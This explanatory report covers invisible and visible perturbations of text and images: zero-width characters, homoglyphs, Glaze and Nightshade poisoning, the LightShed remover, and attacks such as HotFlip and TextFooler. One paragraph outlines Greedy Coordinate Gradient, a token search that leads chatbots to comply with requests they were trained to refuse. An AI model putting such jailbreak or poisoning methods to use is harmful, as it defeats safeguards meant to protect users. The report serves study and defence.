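# Invisible Changes to Text: Why They Are Hard to Make and Why Zero-Width Characters Are Easily Removed

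## How text is stored, displayed and read by a model

Zero-width characters are stored like any letter but take up no space on the screen. They belong to Unicode, the international standard that assigns numbers to letters, digits and signs, and they exist for typesetting. Some tell software where a line may break, and others whether two letters should join. Senders of fraudulent email have also hidden them in web addresses to get past filters. Researchers have proposed that writers scatter them through their pages so that a language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next piece of it, learns less from those pages.

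Both uses depend on a difference between the text a person reads and the text a program receives. Small changes to the colours in a picture can mislead a machine without people noticing. Unnoticed changes are harder to make in ordinary writing, because readers can see a swapped letter or word. Zero-width characters seem to avoid this problem because they change the stored text but not the displayed text. But anyone who collects the text can delete them with a short program, so their usefulness to a writer depends a good deal on whether collectors do so.

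### From storage to screen

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" to demonstrate tiktoken, its program for turning text into the numbers that its models take in. The sentence has 18 characters, including two spaces and an exclamation mark. A computer stores each character as a number, which Unicode calls a code point. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, sets the range of code points at 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (counting in sixteens, with the letters A to F for ten to fifteen), which allows 1,114,112 values. People usually write code points with the prefix U+, so t is U+0074, i is U+0069 and k is U+006B. A space is U+0020, so even plain English sentences contain stored characters that leave no mark on the page.

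Computers handle data in bytes, each holding a value from 0 to 255, and most code points are too large for one byte. UTF-8, the usual encoding for web pages, therefore uses one to four bytes per code point. Code points up to U+007F, which cover unaccented English, take one byte with the same value as the code point. Many other alphabets take two bytes per character, everything from U+0800 to U+FFFF takes three, and the rest take four. The example sentence takes 18 bytes, beginning with 74 69 6B for "tik" and ending with 21 for the exclamation mark.

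UTF-8 encodes the zero-width space, U+200B, as three bytes. The first byte starts with the binary digits 1110 and the other two each start with 10, which leaves sixteen bits for the code point. In binary, 200B is 0010 0000 0000 1011. Filling the sixteen bits with those digits gives 11100010, 10000000 and 10001011, or E2 80 8B in hexadecimal. A program reads these three bytes from a file the same way it reads the bytes of a letter.

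To display the sentence, software looks up its code points in a font and draws glyphs, the shapes that the font supplies for one or more code points. The code points alone therefore don't determine what the sentence looks like, and they don't map one-to-one to glyphs. Many fonts draw f followed by i as a single joined glyph. The Unicode Consortium gives another example, the Cyrillic letter п, which is a single code point whose customary italic form differs between Russia and Serbia.

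Different code points can also look the same, because Unicode encodes letters from different scripts separately. Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430, but most fonts draw them identically. Such pairs are called homoglyphs. A reader sees only glyphs on the screen and cannot tell from them which code points the text contains, or how many.

### From storage to model

A language model doesn't use fonts. A program called a tokeniser cuts the stored text into tokens (units that are often parts of words) and gives each one a number from a fixed list. For cl100k_base, one of the lists that tiktoken offers, OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" cut into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A space is usually in the same token as the start of the next word. An older build of the same OpenAI guide gives the numbers as 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294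 and 0. The model receives these six integers instead of the sentence.

The numbers are labels that have meaning only within their own list. For the same 18 characters, OpenAI gives 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0 under o200k_base, a list for newer models. An early version of the guide, *adds tiktoken example*, has 83, 1134, 30001, 318, 1049, 0. Only the first number, 83, and the last, 0, are the same in all three sequences.

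Inside the model, each label selects a vector, which is a row of learned values. In *Fall of Giants*, a study of attacks on commercial language services, Pajola and Conti (2021) give the example that the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "hello". What the model has learned about a word is tied to that word's tokens.

Training works on the same numbers. The model goes through a text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ExpShield*, who propose hidden characters as protection for writers, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

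$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *x* with the subscript *t* is the token at position *t*, θ is the set of the model's adjustable values and *f* is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the model has received 83 and 1609 and must predict 5963, the label for "token". The step adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gives that label a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. A low total for a text means that the model predicts it well, and a total much lower than that of comparable texts can be a sign that the model has memorised it.

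Text from a web page usually goes through preprocessing before it reaches the tokeniser. Pajola and Conti describe a chain in which documents are preprocessed, then indexed (converted to numbers), then passed to the model. Their preprocessing includes removing markup tags and format controls, as well as splitting the text into words. Here the term is slightly narrower and covers everything that happens to a text between its collection and its tokenisation.

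### Characters that the reader does not see

If a zero-width space is added after "tik" in the example sentence, the screen still shows "tiktoken is great!". The file grows from 18 code points to 19 and from 18 bytes to 21, with the bytes E2 80 8B between the k and the t. The tokeniser works from the file, so it may split the word differently and send the model a different sequence of numbers.

Hidden characters are one of several ways to make displayed text differ from stored text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models cope with altered program code, covers invisible characters, homoglyphs and two control characters. U+202E, a control for right-to-left scripts, can make stored characters appear in another order, and U+0008, the backspace, can make a stored character vanish from the display. Of these four methods, zero-width characters are the simplest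 to use on ordinary prose because all the original letters stay in place and in order.

Five of them matter most. The purposes below come from the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, another chapter of the standard.

| Code point | Name | Bytes in UTF-8 | Purpose in typesetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+200B | Zero-width space | E2 80 8B | Marks a possible word or line break where a script has no visible spaces, as in Thai or Khmer |
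| U+200C | Zero-width non-joiner | E2 80 8C | Keeps neighbouring letters from joining |
| U+200D | Zero-width joiner | E2 80 8D | Asks for neighbouring letters to join |
| U+2060 | Word joiner | E2 81 A0 | Forbids a line break |
| U+FEFF | Zero-width no-break space, or byte order mark | EF BB BF | Signals the encoding at the start of a file; once had the word joiner's job as well |

The names of zero-width characters are easy to confuse. Pajola and Conti, for example, call U+200C the joiner, which is the name of U+200D. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* effectively treats U+200C as a space, although the Unicode Consortium specifies that it does not affect word or line boundaries.

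The name "zero-width" is also slightly inaccurate, because these characters can sometimes change how text looks. When software justifies a line, it may add space between letters, and the Unicode Consortium notes that this can include letters with a U+200B between them. A non-joiner between f and i prevents the joined shape in fonts that have one, and in Arabic script it visibly breaks the connection between two letters. In English text in a common font, none of the five characters is normally visible.

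Zero-width characters in a text do not prove that someone meant to hide something. Persian, several Indic scripts and many emoji need zero-width joiners or non-joiners to display correctly. U+FEFF can appear by accident when a program appends one file to another and leaves the byte order mark from the start of the second file in the middle of the result.

According to the Unicode Consortium, software that analyses text ordinarily ignores format characters, and a spell-checker or search function should filter out the joiners before comparing words, with exceptions for scripts in which they carry meaning. A tokeniser that passes these characters on to a model therefore gives them an influence that their designers did not intend. Both attackers and writers trying to protect their text exploit this.

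### Attack, defence and removal

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. In Pajola and Conti's notation, a model *F* classifies an input *x* as *y*₁, and the attacker looks for a small change ε such that *F*(*x* + ε) = *y*₂, a different answer. When *x* is a sentence, adding ε means inserting, deleting or replacing characters.

Their own demonstration used Google Translate. They entered the English sentence "I wanna kill you" with zero-width characters inside, and it returned the Italian "ti voglio bene", which means "I love you". The only visible sign of the change was the input box's character counter, which showed 31 although the sentence has 16 visible characters. That count fits one hidden character in each of the 15 gaps. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to homoglyphs, reorderings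 and deletions. It reported that a single hidden change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable systems, and that three were enough to break most of the models tested.

A protective perturbation is a change that authors make to their own work so that AI systems learn less from it. It takes effect at a different moment, during training, and the input that matters afterwards is the author's original text. Liu and colleagues set the problem up with two parties, a data owner who publishes a text and a trainer who collects it from the web. The owner releases an altered version, *x* with the subscript δ, and picks the alteration δ that solves

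$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*_\delta)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*_\delta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(D\cup x_\delta;\theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the trainer, who fits a model in the normal way by minimizing its loss on the altered text and all the other data, *D*. The left-hand part describes the owner, who wants the resulting model's loss on the original text, *x*, to be as high as possible, so that the model predicts *x* badly.

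The owner may add characters to the original text but may not delete or replace any. The number of edits divided by the length of the text must also stay below a limit *b*, called the perturbation budget. Adding one zero-width space to "tiktoken is great!" is one edit to 18 characters, or about 5.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues want a small budget partly so that pages still load quickly, and partly so that the protection might still work when the trainer's data processing leaves only some of the hidden characters.

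They also assume a "moderate" trainer, who ignores rules against crawling (the automatic collection of web pages) but makes no special effort to get past a protection. The owner wants only to keep one text from being memorised, without damaging the model in general. An attacker doesn't limit the harm in this way. The two kinds of perturbation differ mainly in this aim, and the bytes in the file may well be identical.

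Zero-width characters such as U+200B can be used for attack or defence. In late 2018 the security company Avanan found a campaign of phishing emails, meant to trick people into giving up passwords, that got past Microsoft's checks in Office 365. According to Pajola and Conti, the senders had put zero-width characters in the middle of the malicious web addresses. A spam filter operator who deletes these characters protects the people who receive the mail. But a novelist might put the same characters into a chapter online to keep it out of AI training, and a company that deletes them removes that protection.

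Pajola and Conti use "defence" for a check that neutralises hidden characters in incoming text, while Liu and colleagues use it for the hidden characters themselves. In this report, "defence" means the author's protection of a text. "Removal" means the collector of the text getting rid of hidden characters, whether the collector runs a mail filter or assembles training data, and whether or not the aim is to undo a protection.

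## Why a picture can be altered invisibly and a sentence cannot

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has one value for red, one for green and one for blue. A program can change every one of those numbers slightly without people noticing, and since 2023 illustrators have had tools that use such changes to protect their pictures from AI training. Words cannot be altered slightly in this way. The sentence "The committee will now consider the report before the end of June" contains 12 words, and replacing any of them produces a sentence that looks different.

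### How small changes to pixels add up

Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Image models often rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so that one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. If *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one, a hidden change has the form

$$x' = x + \delta,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here δ holds one small number for each colour value, and ε is the limit on how far any single value may move. (Pajola and Conti write ε for the change itself, but work on images generally uses it for the limit.) With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. Most values then have 17 possible settings, and the number of different pictures within the limit has about 185,000 digits. Most viewers can barely tell these pictures apart.

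Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out why changes of this size can matter to a machine, starting from the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. For weights *w*, the change δ moves the total by

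$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

An attacker gets the largest possible shift by raising every value with a positive weight, and lowering every value with a negative weight, by the full ε, so that no product of a weight and a change cancels another. If the picture has *n* values and the weights have an average absolute size of *m*, the shift is ε × *m* × *n*. As pictures get larger, the shift grows with the number of values, while the limit on each value stays the same.

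For the photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. Each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Random changes of the same size shift the total far less because about half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and every value is raised or lowered by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.12, nearly 400 times smaller. Random grain in a photograph therefore seldom confuses a classifier, while a chosen pattern with no more grain may do so easily.

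Whether a shift of 47 is enough to change a picture's class depends on the picture's total. A picture with a total of 10 needs a change of less than two steps in 255 at each value. But a mid-grey picture, with every value at 0.5, would have a total of about 750 if the weights lined up perfectly with it, and a shift of 47 would not be enough. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a geometric explanation. The distance that a picture must travel to change class is essentially the size of its total divided by the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When the weights point in a random direction in a space of many dimensions, they are very unlikely to line up with the picture, so its total is usually small and the distance short. The textbook therefore calls high dimension a potential cause of adversarial examples, but this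 does not prove that every classifier has them.

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for a similar recipe to work, since their designers chose components that make training easy. In place of the weights the attacker uses the gradient, a list of slopes giving, for each colour value, how fast the network's error *J* would rise if that value went up a little:

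$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

As before, θ stands for the adjustable values, and *y* is the correct answer. One backward pass through the network produces all 150,528 slopes, so the attack takes very little computation. An ε of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a photograph. That is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit picture after GoogLeNet rescales its input.

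Goodfellow and colleagues allowed much larger changes to handwritten digits. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent got 99 per cent wrong when each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large are easy to see, but they justify them by pointing out that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them without difficulty. The photograph is therefore better evidence for invisible change, because people can see the changes to the digits and ignore them.

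### No value lies between two words

A language model's input can't be changed by a tiny amount, the way a pixel's brightness can change by one step in 255. The tokeniser turns text into numbered tokens from a finite list, and no token is partway between "now" and "not". Tokens with consecutive numbers can have unrelated meanings, so adding 1 to a token's number isn't a small change either.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. The 12 words about the committee are common enough that each is a single token. An attacker who replaces exactly one of them has 12 positions and 50,256 alternatives at each, or 603,072 possible substitutions. Practically all of them visibly change the sentence. Most produce nonsense, such as "The committee will banana consider the report". Some produce a good sentence with another meaning, for instance by replacing "consider"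 with "reject". A few, such as "review", stay close to the original meaning, but the reader still sees a different word. Allowing a second substitution raises the number of candidates to about 167 billion but doesn't make the changes harder to notice.

Each label selects a vector inside the model, and an attacker could shift the numbers in that vector by tiny amounts, as with the pixels of an image. The model would process the shifted vector without trouble, but the attacker then has to turn it back into text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers, so the 50,257 tokens are scattered points in a very large space, and a small step away from one of them almost always ends where there is no token. The attacker has to use the nearest token instead, which after a small step is the original one, so the text does not change. A step long enough to end nearer another token gives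 the reader a different word.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add that replacing every word in a sentence with a near neighbour, as image methods shift every pixel, would make the sentence ungrammatical even if each replacement were a real word. They conclude that in language "all changes are perceptible". Their remark concerns letters and words, and the zero-width characters that later researchers tried are an exception.

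In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) also judged the usual small perturbations unsuitable for language. They instead searched a continuous space of learned representations and generated new text from it. This text can read naturally because it comes from a model trained on real sentences. The method helps an attacker who is free to submit any sentence, but not a novelist who wants to publish her own chapter, because it replaces her words.

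### Searching for a swap that works

Gradients are still useful for text, because they can help an attacker choose among whole tokens even though they cannot produce a token in between. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, devised an efficient way of doing this for classifiers that read text character by character. They write each character as a list with one entry for every sign in the alphabet, all zeros except for a 1 at the character's own place. Replacing character *a* with character *b* turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The network's gradient includes a slope for every entry, even for the entries that are currently 0, and the estimated rise in the loss from the replacement is

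$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the slope at the last letter of "mood" is 1.1 for a capital P and −0.2 for d. The estimate for changing d to P is then 1.3, which the attacker compares with the estimates for all other changes. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Testing each one exactly would take 13,800 runs of the classifier, whereas HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them from one forward and one backward pass.

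The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable when a pixel moves by one step in 255. Replacing a character is a much larger change, so the estimate may be inaccurate. HotFlip compensates by recomputing the slopes after each change and following ten promising sequences of changes in parallel.

Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for character changes that would fool a classifier that sorts news items into four subjects. In an item about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier's answer from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. The search could change at most 10 per cent of the characters and needed about 4 per cent on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of items, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence.

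None of this hides the swap, because the search ranks changes by their effect on the model's error, not by how the result looks. One of HotFlip's safeguards makes the changes more conspicuous. To keep a text's meaning from changing, it allows a character swap only if the new word is not in the vocabulary, so a successful swap is normally a misspelling. The researchers' experiment also shows that small shifts in the vectors have little to do with real edits. After they retrained the classifier on vectors with added noise, a common way of hardening a model, HotFlip still succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before. Retraining on texts with real character swaps reduced its success rate to 69 per cent.

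Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), applies the same idea to the tokens of a chatbot's input. The attacker wants the model to answer a request that it was trained to refuse, and the loss is low when the model begins to comply. At each position it may change, the program computes a slope for every token in the list and keeps the tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss as candidates. Because the slopes are again only estimates, it then runs the model on a sample of these substitutions, adopts the best one and repeats the process. With 256 candidates at each of 12 positions, it would sample from 3,072 substitutions instead of 603,072. The resulting string looks strange, which doesn't matter to an attacker typing it into a chat window. Liu and colleagues also use token search in ExpShield, but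 they restrict it to additions that the reader does not see, because an author cares how the text looks.

Researchers can add rules that preserve a sentence's meaning, but these eliminate most of the possible replacements. When Ebrahimi and colleagues switched from changing characters to changing whole words, they required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a very similar word vector, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two replacements per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 per cent of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. In one, "good" became "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review.

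Alzantot and colleagues reached 97 per cent on longer film reviews with a method that needs no gradient. Their program picks a word, finds close synonyms, discards those that fit the context badly and keeps the one that most favours the wrong answer. It repeats this over many copies of the text and combines the most successful ones. In one review the changes included "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier's output went from negative to positive. The program had a much larger allowance than in the other study: it could replace up to a fifth of the words, and on average replaced about one in seven. The two studies also attacked different models, so the gap between 2 and 97 per cent does not show which search is better. In both studies, a reader who has the original can point to every replaced word.

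### Measuring how far an input has moved

The limit ε is useful because it roughly follows what people notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the *l*ₚ norms, the family of distances used to measure ε, as a good proxy for human perception of images. The match is imperfect, though. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values a great deal and nobody notices, while a faint regular pattern across a clear sky can show even though every change is tiny. Makers of image-protection tools therefore often use distances designed to match human judgement more closely.

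With text, as *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) observes, it is not even clear how to measure the distance between two inputs. The usual candidate is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters that turns one text into the other. HotFlip's limit is of this kind, and so is the perturbation budget in ExpShield. Applied to the committee's sentence, edit distance gives these values:

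| Change | Edit distance | What appears on the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "now" becomes "not" | 1 | A different word | Reversed |
| "report" becomes "reportt" | 1 | A misspelling | Unchanged |
| "consider" becomes "review" | 6 | A different word | Nearly unchanged |
| The Latin o in "report" becomes a Cyrillic о | 1 | No difference in most fonts | Unchanged |
| A zero-width space goes into "report" | 1 | No difference | Unchanged |

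Four of the changes have an edit distance of 1, yet one of them reverses the committee's decision and another is invisible to the reader. The change with the largest distance barely affects the meaning. A stricter limit on edit distance therefore doesn't make edits less visible, as a smaller ε does for changes to a picture, and 1 is already the smallest distance an edit can have.

Researchers have tried to supplement the count with measures of meaning. Alzantot and colleagues, for example, compare words by the distance between their vectors, after adjusting the vectors so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. That helps to exclude "bad" as a replacement for "good". But a measure of meaning does not measure how visible a change is, since "kids" and "youngsters" mean almost the same and look nothing alike. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language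 Processing* (2019) also notes that ordinary grammar-checking software can find invalid words and syntactic errors, which is a further problem for an attacker who has to avoid notice.

### How Glaze and Nightshade use the room in a picture

Glaze and Nightshade are programs from the University of Chicago that artists run on their pictures before posting them, to defend them against text-to-image models. These models train on very large collections of captioned images and produce pictures from written descriptions. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes what such tools do with the formula for an adversarial perturbation, *x* + δ, where *x* is the original picture and δ is the change, with a limit on how different the result may look. The artist does not know the design of the model that will later train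 on the picture.

Glaze protects an artist's style. A company or a hobbyist can take a general text-to-image model, train it further on a few of one artist's works and then order new pictures in that artist's manner. To prevent this, Glaze first chooses a target style from artists whose work is in the public domain. According to Martin and colleagues, the target should be neither very close to the artist's own style, which would protect little, nor so far away that the changes would show. Glaze then makes a copy of the picture in the target style, keeping its composition and most of its colours. The artist never publishes this copy. It serves as a goal for the last step, in which Glaze looks for the small change δ that solves

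$$\min_\delta\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\Phi(x_T)\big)\quad\text{with visible change}\le p$$

Φ is a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style, and *x* with the subscript *T* is the copy in the target style. The resulting picture looks like the original to people, but the feature extractor produces roughly the same numbers for it as for the copy. A model trained on such pictures learns to associate the artist's name with the wrong style.

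*Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation by one of the developers, gives results for budgets *p* of 0.05 and 0.1. Protection improves as the budget grows, but artists become less willing to post the altered picture in place of the original. A picture can therefore be changed only so much before someone notices, and that limit depends on who is looking. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator quoted in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works*, can sometimes see the changes in her own work and calls them a "necessary sacrifice".

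Nightshade uses the same kind of change for a more aggressive purpose. Its user picks two unrelated concepts, such as "dog" and "cat". Nightshade has a text-to-image model produce a picture of a cat, then alters a real photograph of a dog so that its features come close to the cat's. People still see a dog, and the caption still contains the word "dog". A model that trains on enough of these photographs begins to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan measures the visible change with LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people, and shows examples in which this measure is limited to 0.07.

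Nightshade works with surprisingly few pictures because even an enormous training set contains relatively few images of any one concept. When Shan tested a crude attack that pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, the effect on the model SD-XL was apparent with 1,000 false pairs but not with 500. After training on 200 Nightshade pictures, the same model produced wrong images even for prompts about related concepts. Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, told Scientific American that tools like this could push companies to pay for licensed data by making unlicensed data more expensive to use.

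A version of Glaze for prose would need most of the same parts, and several of them exist. Language models supply features for a text, a program can rewrite a chapter in another author's manner, and gradient-guided search can rank token swaps by how far they move the features towards those of the rewritten chapter. The constraint *p* is missing. Glaze can spread its change over hundreds of thousands of values and stop before a viewer notices. A program for prose would have to replace words, and by the time it had moved the features far enough, the prose would no longer be the author's. A Nightshade for text has the same problem, because a passage that reads correctly to people but teaches a model something false about dogs would have to contain the false statement somewhere.

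Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, list protective methods for text as well as for pictures, video and sound, so researchers have not given up on protecting text. But these methods must either make changes that readers can see or use something in the file that doesn't appear on the page.

### Removing the protection from pictures

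Someone trying to remove the perturbations can also change every pixel slightly without spoiling the picture, but simple processing does not always work. In Shan's own tests, Glaze kept working after the copier added random noise to the pictures, compressed them as JPEG files, or added noise and then tried to remove it. Programs that learn what the perturbations look like have been better at removing them.

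The best known of them is *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Because anyone can obtain the protection tools, the team could run them on its own pictures and subtract each clean picture from its protected version to get the exact perturbation. The team used these examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed form. An autoencoder normally learns to reproduce its input, but LightShed's learns to output only an estimate of the perturbation, written δ̂.

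The next step is to decide whether the picture had any protection. Martin and colleagues explain that LightShed computes the entropy of the estimate, a number that is near zero when almost all its values are the same and higher when they vary. A clean picture should give a nearly blank estimate. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate:

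$$x_{\text{clean}} = x' - \hat\delta$$

Some error remains wherever the estimated perturbation differs from the actual one. Deleting zero-width characters from a page of English leaves no error, because the visible letters were never altered.

In tests on Nightshade, LightShed recognised 99.98 per cent of the protected pictures and classified every unprotected picture correctly. Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model can recognise the work of several tools, including Glaze. According to the University of Cambridge, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, so a working remover affects many artists. The team describes its work as a warning to them and, according to the LightShed project page, shares the code only on request and for research.

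The figure of 99.98 per cent is for detection. Removal is harder to score because a picture may look clean and still mislead a model that trains on it. Pleimling and colleagues ran LightShed on pictures protected by a third method, Mist, which disturbs how an image generator turns noise into a picture. They then trained a generator on the cleaned pictures and asked people to compare its output with that of a generator trained on pictures that had never been protected. People preferred the output from the unprotected pictures in over 85 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that much of Mist's effect had survived. The panel had only 15 members and all the pictures were of cats, so the result is a reason for caution about how widely LightShed works but is little evidence of its performance on Nightshade.

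Pleimling and colleagues used a much simpler method. They gave protected pictures to general image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image", without mentioning the protection. One test used 19 Van Gogh paintings treated with Mist. When a generator was trained on the treated paintings, an automatic style classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3 per cent of the new pictures. When the editing model FLUX cleaned the paintings before training, the figure was 74.6 per cent. Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1 per cent, so the style came back only in part. In all, they removed protection applied by six schemes, which did not include Glaze or Nightshade.

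Martin and colleagues offer a reason why removers can find the perturbations so easily. In the pictures they analysed, the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade had a regular structure that followed the content of the picture, and applying one tool after the other made the structure easier to detect. Zakuga puts each of her pictures through Nightshade and then Glaze, on Zhao's recommendation. This may protect them better against a trainer who ignores the perturbations but less well against one who looks for them. Martin and colleagues also report, from earlier tests of another removal method, that flat, lightly textured pictures are easier to clean than busy ones, where the perturbation blends in.

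Developers could respond by accounting for the remover when they compute the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces from manipulation. They had it recompute its perturbation after each round of cleaning by an editing model, and the final version withstood the cleaner for 17 per cent of the 17 test pictures. They also point out that someone protecting a picture has only one attempt, since anyone may keep a copy of the published version and clean it years later with a better model.

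## What readers notice in altered spelling, words and phrasing

Readers can overlook visible changes to a text. Proofreaders miss misspellings, and few people would notice that "large" had replaced "big". Between 2018 and 2022, researchers built several programs that tried to exploit this, mostly to mislead classifiers of reviews, emails or news items. Some programs changed letters, and others replaced words with synonyms or rephrased whole sentences.

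### Misspelled words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) present DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. The program is designed for an attacker who can only submit texts to a classifier and read the scores it returns. It first finds the words that matter most to the score. The simplest of its four scoring methods replaces one word at a time with a marker for "unknown" and records how much the score changes. The program then misspells the top-ranked words until it reaches its edit limit. It can swap two neighbouring letters, or replace, delete or insert one, so "Computer" becomes "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". In one example, the last word of "this film has a special place in my heart" becomes "herat".

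These misspellings worked well against classifiers that processed whole words, because such classifiers had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. The dictionary often had no more than 50,000 words, while there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, so a random misspelling almost always produced an unknown word. Gao and colleagues tested a spam classifier on emails that averaged 190 words. With up to 30 misspellings per email, its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to between 26 and 56 per cent, depending on the scoring method. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 68 per cent. But 30 misspellings in 190 words is about one word in six, which any reader would notice.

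*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) needed fewer edits because its program tries several versions of each important word and keeps the most damaging one. For "foolish" it might try "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and the synonym "silly". In the same study, 297 paid workers marked whatever looked wrong in a mixture of original and altered texts. They found only 30 per cent of the errors the program had added, but also only 38 per cent of those already there, which made up a third of all the errors. Film reviews and online comments are full of slips, so a few more don't stand out, but a copy-edited novel has very few, and a reader has more reason to stop at each one.

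Software also catches much of what readers miss. TextBugger changed how Amazon's sentiment service classified every film review in the test, but its success rate fell to 21 per cent after Microsoft's spelling checker corrected the altered reviews. The checker did worst on synonyms, correcting fewer than one in ten.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a program called ANTHRO to collect more than 600,000 real misspellings from over 18 million sentences, mostly from social media, online comments and search queries. ANTHRO groups words by sound with an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code. To replace a word, it looks for spellings that sound alike and differ by only a letter or so, such as "dirrty" for "dirty".

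To test how natural the older programs' misspellings were, Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on online news. Only 7 per cent of TextBugger's variants appeared there, compared with 56 per cent of ANTHRO's. When people compared sentences altered by the two programs, they more often picked ANTHRO's as the work of a human, though each average came from only about 50 observations. They found "stuupid" more believable than "sutpid", and some judged by what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments. A spelling corrector also reduced ANTHRO's average success rate less, from 81 to 74 per cent, compared with 81 to 66 for TextBugger. A writer of comments can therefore pass off other people's misspellings as his own, but in a published chapter "stuupid" looks like a human mistake.

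### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Replacing whole words avoids the spelling checker. TextFooler, the program in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's scores. It skips common function words. For each of the others, starting with the most influential, it collects up to 50 close synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a network that turns sentences into vectors. If one of the remaining synonyms changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence and moves on to the next word.

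The main target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often retrained as a classifier. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86 to 11.5 per cent by replacing 17 per cent of the words. On longer reviews, it cut accuracy from 91 to 14 per cent by replacing 6 per cent of the words.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes examples of altered reviews. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which changed BERT's classification from positive to negative. "Gargantuan" is a synonym for "great" when "great" refers to size. In another review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". TextFooler checks part of speech, but one altered review still contains the ungrammatical phrase "we can appreciative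 it anyway".

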